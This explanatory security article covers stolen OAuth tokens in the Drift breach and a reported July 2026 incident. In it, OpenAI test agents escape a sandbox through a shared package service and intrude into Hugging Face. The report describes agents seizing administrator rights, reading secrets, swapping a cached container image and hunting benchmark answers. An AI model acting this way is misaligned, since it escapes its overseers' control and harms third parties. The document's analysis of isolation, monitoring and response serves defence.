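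However, a customer of a hosted agent can't harden the vendor's servers. It can choose the vendor and restrict the credentials it hands over, so the identity-first view is more practical for such agents. A company that runs its own agent controls both the servers and the credentials, and it can keep the tokens off the agent host by having a proxy hold them.

### Making a stolen token less useful

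**Scope** is the set of actions a token permits. Mandiant found integrations that only needed to read logs but could also edit or delete stored data. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, but Drift's credential could export the text of support cases. Cloudflare doesn't say whether Drift needed that access. If it didn't, a narrower token would have kept the intruders from getting the 104 API tokens.

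**Binding** makes a token work only from a particular address or for a particular program. Address rules are simpler, but CyberScoop reports that many companies skip them for automated connections because someone has to set them up by hand with help from every vendor involved. Okta adds that many online services don't offer them at all.

A token can instead be tied to its sender with a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which works in three steps:

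1. The agent's software creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it asks for an access token, the login service ties the token to the public key.
3. The software signs each later request with the private key, and the receiving service refuses any request without a valid signature.

A thief who copies the token can't produce the signature without also copying the private key, so the vendor should store that key where an intruder on the server can't read it, for example in a hardware security chip. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) also recommends mutual TLS, an alternative that uses certificates to prove the identity of both sides of a connection. Mutual TLS is also vulnerable if the intruder obtains the certificate's private key.

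**Short-lived tokens** give less protection when the theft is quick. A one-hour access token lasts about 18 times as long as the export of Cloudflare's data took. Short-lived tokens would still have forced the intruders to obtain new ones during their days of preparation, but a stolen refresh token can supply them, so the company has to replace refresh tokens too. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its third-party connections every week. The intruders had access to its Salesforce account for about four and a half days before the export, so a weekly change on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of interrupting them. That assumes they could not also steal the new secret from Drift. A thief who knew the schedule could also export the data on the first day.

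**Giving each agent a separate identity**, as Microsoft does on its Cloud PCs, also helps after a theft. Google advised Drift customers to look for odd behaviour by the Salesforce user that Drift connected as. This is much harder if several tools share that user. Mandiant also recommends removing connections that nobody uses. Sophos's subsidiary Secureworks had shut down its Drift connections in April 2025, four months before the data thefts.

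**Revocation** cancels a credential before it expires. At Drift it came late and initially covered too little. The Salesforce tokens stopped working on 20 August, two days after the last theft in Google's timeline. Salesloft asked administrators that day to reconnect Drift but did not tell them that tokens had been stolen, and Cloudflare learned that it was a victim only on 23 August. The three-day delay mattered because revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the passwords and keys in the stolen data, which customers had to find and replace themselves.

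Salesloft also said at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. The intruders had already used email tokens on 9 August, but Google did not report this until 28 August, when it revoked those tokens. When a host that holds many credentials is compromised, revoking all of them at once is safer than waiting for evidence about each one.

Okta wants services to warn one another automatically about compromised accounts and to support a standard way of revoking tokens. Without that, a customer has to know who can cancel each credential. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by changing its own keys, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Those customers had to revoke each key at the service that issued it and check that the old key no longer worked, a step Cline missed with its npm token.

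## OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026: isolated containers that shared a package service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Both companies concluded that the agents, which nobody had hijacked, were looking for the benchmark's answers.

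The Drift thieves hardly had to deal with a network boundary, because many of the tokens they stole worked from other computers. OpenAI's test environment depended on a network boundary that blocked direct connections to the internet but failed at a service many runs were allowed to use.

### One container per run

OpenAI's technical report describes an environment for training and testing models. Each run had its own container, which gave the agent tools such as a command line, Python and a browser. OpenAI set the network rules separately from the container, and they varied with the work. OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access or tools, while others could install software or read web pages.

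The containers in the July tests had no direct internet access. They got software through a package service, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran itself. The service fetched components from public registries and passed them to the containers, which reduced outside connections and made installation more reliable. OpenAI could also give a run access to a web cache, which retrieved internet content under centrally enforced rules.

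OpenAI gave many runs the same login to the package service because they all needed the service to install software. Sharing a login avoids creating and revoking one for every short run, and it may have seemed harmless for fetching public components. But the login also let agents store files on the service, where agents in other runs could read them.

Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that all these separate containers were the same user to the package service. The service therefore could not give one run fewer rights than another. In June, agents found a way to turn the shared login into administrator access, so every run with that login could do the same.

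Between May and July, agents repeatedly got past the network boundary through the package service.

### A permitted connection that led further

A container's network rules list the machines it may contact, but not the machines that those can contact in turn:

Run ↛ internet

Run → package service → internet

The second path existed because the package service had to download software from the internet. This is safe as long as the service fetches only packages, but an agent that can make it send other requests gains the service's network access.

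On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine beneath its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, and the agent went through the package service instead. Stronger container isolation would have kept the agent off the virtual machine but left the package service open as a way out.

The service also connected the runs to one another, much as Cline's cache connected its two jobs. Agents replaced a trusted container image in the service's cache with one of their own. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run fetched the replacement, but a machine that fetched it would have run the agents' code.

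On 26 May, agents in a separate research run used the web cache to create content on Hugging Face, with credentials that had been public on the internet. OpenAI found no link between this and the July intrusion. A cache meant for reading the web should refuse requests that change anything.

A company can look for such routes by asking four questions about every service its agents may use:

| Question | OpenAI's package service before the July repairs |
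|---|---|
| Where can the service itself connect? | The public internet |
| Who else can read what an agent stores there? | Agents in other runs |
| Which login does the agent use? | One that many runs shared |
| What could someone reach from the service's own servers? | Other research systems, as agents did on 19 July |

In an office, the same questions apply to package stores, log collectors, ticket systems and the proxies that hold credentials.

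### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI's account includes several signs of trouble before anything happened at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent that cannot open the files for a spreadsheet task tries to reach the internet through the package service, and fails |
| 26 May | Agents succeed; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package service |
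| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, which continues |
| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent traffic makes the service unavailable; responders discover the takeover and shut the service down |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
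| 19 July | Agents spread inside OpenAI's research systems, and an alert leads to a full investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

The 27 June alert was the best chance to prevent the intrusion. Responders worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange information and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Staff may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, and so treated a real alarm as normal.

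OpenAI's staff saw its agents misbehaving in May and again in June, according to the company's report, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance. The first agents got into Hugging Face two weeks after the June alert. In August, before the report came out, Willison (2026) had suggested a different explanation, that OpenAI could easily have missed a few misbehaving agents among thousands of parallel tasks.

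OpenAI's three main alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came at weekends. That may be a coincidence, but Hugging Face also traces much of its intrusion to a weekend. Agents work as fast at weekends as on weekdays, so a company needs someone on call then who has the authority to stop them.

### Spread inside OpenAI on 19 July

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud store. At about 16:00 they took control of a server that the package service ran on, then gained administrator rights over a cluster, a group of servers that Kubernetes manages together. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of the research environment to the internet. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI says the activity did not affect customer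 data or products.

OpenAI has since set a stricter rule for the system that monitors its models' reasoning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they should pause the work. Under such a rule, responders would have stopped the 19 July runs by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That claim is easier to make in hindsight, and on 27 June the alert worked but the response was the problem.

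One group of agents regained administrator access on 19 July with key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, so they didn't need to steal it again. Horatau blames the clean-up after the first takeover, but the material probably came from a second takeover that nobody had yet noticed, because OpenAI's timeline dates the theft of the service's signing key to 13 July, a week after the rebuild.

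### What held and what failed at Hugging Face

The agents entered Hugging Face through the systems that process datasets its users upload. They ran code on 41 workers, the programs that do this processing. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator or server-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, reported that the intrusion had spread to several internal clusters and that credentials had been stolen. Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

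| Boundary | Result |
|---|---|
| Between a worker and the server beneath it | Failed: agents took full control of at least one production server |
| Between clusters | Failed: a single credential opened several |
| Around the private code repositories | Failed: agents joined the company VPN with a stolen key and downloaded four repositories |
| Around stored credentials and cluster keys | Partly held: controls refused 84 operations, but agents read one object containing 136 keys |
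| Around an internal dataset database | Partly held: agents read from it but did not change it |
| Around customers' content | Mostly held: agents accessed five datasets |
| Around published software | Held: no altered software reached users |

The credential that opened several clusters belonged to an internal connector, a program that gives staff access to them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that a configuration error had given the connector's shared account full administrator rights. Hugging Face had made much the same mistake as OpenAI, dividing its systems into separate units and then giving many of them the same login.

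Hugging Face restricted its code repositories to its own network, but an agent that could read the VPN key could join that network from an outside machine. This kind of restriction therefore depends on how well the key is protected.

The five datasets had names and files that suggested a link to the benchmark, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the count of five covers only customers' content, not the internal systems that the agents also reached.

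The noze and OpenAI accounts agree that none of the agents' changes reached users, although the agents had permission to change code. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches, but OpenAI's later report says that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, which never became part of the product. Neither account establishes how much of this was due to Hugging Face's release process and how much to the agents having little reason to alter its software.

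Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the intrusion while it was under way, but its system did not give the alerts a high enough priority to summon staff quickly. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week. It also closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters will run.

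### The claim about the production database

Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* says that damage stopped where controls including "private-link allowlists held". A private link connects a private network directly to one service, and an allowlist limits who may use the link. If such a list kept the agents out of Hugging Face's main production database, this would be a rare documented case of a network rule stopping an intruder who already had the password.

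OpenAI's timeline shows the agents mapping the production database servers on the morning of 12 July and obtaining production database credentials that afternoon. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) describes attempts on the same day to reach managed databases with cloud credentials. None of these accounts reports that the agents got into the main database.

This claim is plausible but unconfirmed. Hatagale doesn't name the database that the allowlist protected. Hatagale also credits both the allowlist and an admission policy (a rule about which programs a cluster will accept) in the same sentence, but says elsewhere that no such policy blocked the agents' most powerful programs. Limited cloud permissions could also explain the result, since Hatagale reports that they blocked every real change the agents attempted.

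It also cannot apply to every database. The agents read Hugging Face's internal dataset database with a password they found on a worker, and the network did not block them. Network records showed no bulk copying, so the damage was limited.

### From fixing the service to removing it

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI tried to secure the package service by removing the shared credential from new runs, blocking the functions it knew to be vulnerable and restricting the requests agents could send. It left the service connected to the internet. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents reached an outside website through a route OpenAI had not closed.

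On 20 July, OpenAI began removing the routes themselves.

| Change | Route it closes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Run every workload in a microVM | From a container to the machine beneath it | Any service the microVM may contact |
| Refuse all outbound traffic at first | From a run to other systems | Connections that OpenAI allows later |
| Block, then remove, the package service | To the internet, and between runs | Other shared services |
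| Delete the private links to the web cache | From the research environment to the cache | Private links to other systems |
| Prevent the creation of public entry points | From the internet into the environment | Routes that start inside |

Removing the package service closed two routes at once, but it also means agents can no longer install whatever they need in the middle of a task. A company in the same position could put an approved set of packages in the image from which each microVM starts. The agent would then have most of the software it needs without a live connection to a shared store.

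After OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, the agents found a new route within hours. This suggests that fixing flaws one by one is a poor defence when agents can search continuously for the next one. The two rounds of repair are not a controlled comparison, though, because the agents used a different flaw the second time.

### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI warns in its plan of action that blocking direct internet access is not enough if a run can still reach the internet indirectly. It lists shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links as possible "transitive paths". OpenAI now bars high-risk runs from both direct and indirect internet access, except for a cached web service when a task requires it. Other research runs can use that service only with case-by-case approval.

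The plan puts network controls around high-risk runs at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. Neither a run nor a compromised service should be able to change its own boundary or open a new route out. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services so that none offers a less protected way around the boundary. Even if agents take over an entire cluster, they should have few or no routes out of it.

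Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1%. Now suppose that the layers share an administrator's credential, which has a 5% chance of leaking and defeats both at once. To keep each layer's total risk at 10%, its chance of failing for other reasons must be about 5.3%. The chance that both fail is then

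0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or about 5.3%. Each layer looks as strong as before when tested alone, but together they fail five times as often.

OpenAI's old environment had shared weaknesses of this kind. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The tool had already raised its alert, but the agents might have been able to interfere with it if they had obtained those credentials earlier. A company should keep its firewall and monitoring credentials off the systems those tools protect, under a separate administrator account.

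Good boundaries also weaken over time as people change settings. OpenAI therefore plans to have its own models attack the environment regularly and is adding decoys that raise an alarm when touched. Its report gives no results from attacks on the new design.

### How far the case applies to office agents

OpenAI was testing how well these models could hack without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available in a more restricted form, played a smaller part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face worker, and others read private data.

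OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a lot. When the models ran with the instructions and supporting software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI calls the result preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its prototypes.

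Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a noticeable risk at a large company. If 5% of runs misbehaved without safeguards and 0.05% with them, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would still see about five cases a day. The 5% is invented, and the true rate for office work is probably far lower, because few office tasks ask an agent to break into anything. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* rightly warns against estimating a general rate from one unusual evaluation.

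The benchmark also contained tasks that may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through the package service. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents doing office work face the same pressure from tasks they may be unable to complete, because links break and permissions are missing. The 8 May attempt began when the agent could not open the files linked in a spreadsheet, during training unrelated to any hacking test.

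The network lesson applies more directly than the behaviour, because it doesn't depend on why an agent misbehaves. Someone who hijacks an office agent supplies the hostile goal, and can use a model without safeguards to plan the attack. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could escape this kind of sandbox and attack most networks if someone built the right tools around it. His view is not a test result. AISI found that the newer open model GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a weakly defended network, which gives some reason for doubt, though an intruder might need only one badly protected shared service.

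SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that ordinary companies rely on familiar measures such as isolation and short-lived credentials. An office agent also needs to be allowed to report that a file is unavailable and hand the task back, so that it has less reason to look for another way to get the file. If the agent keeps trying connections that the firewall refuses, the company should pause it before investigating why.
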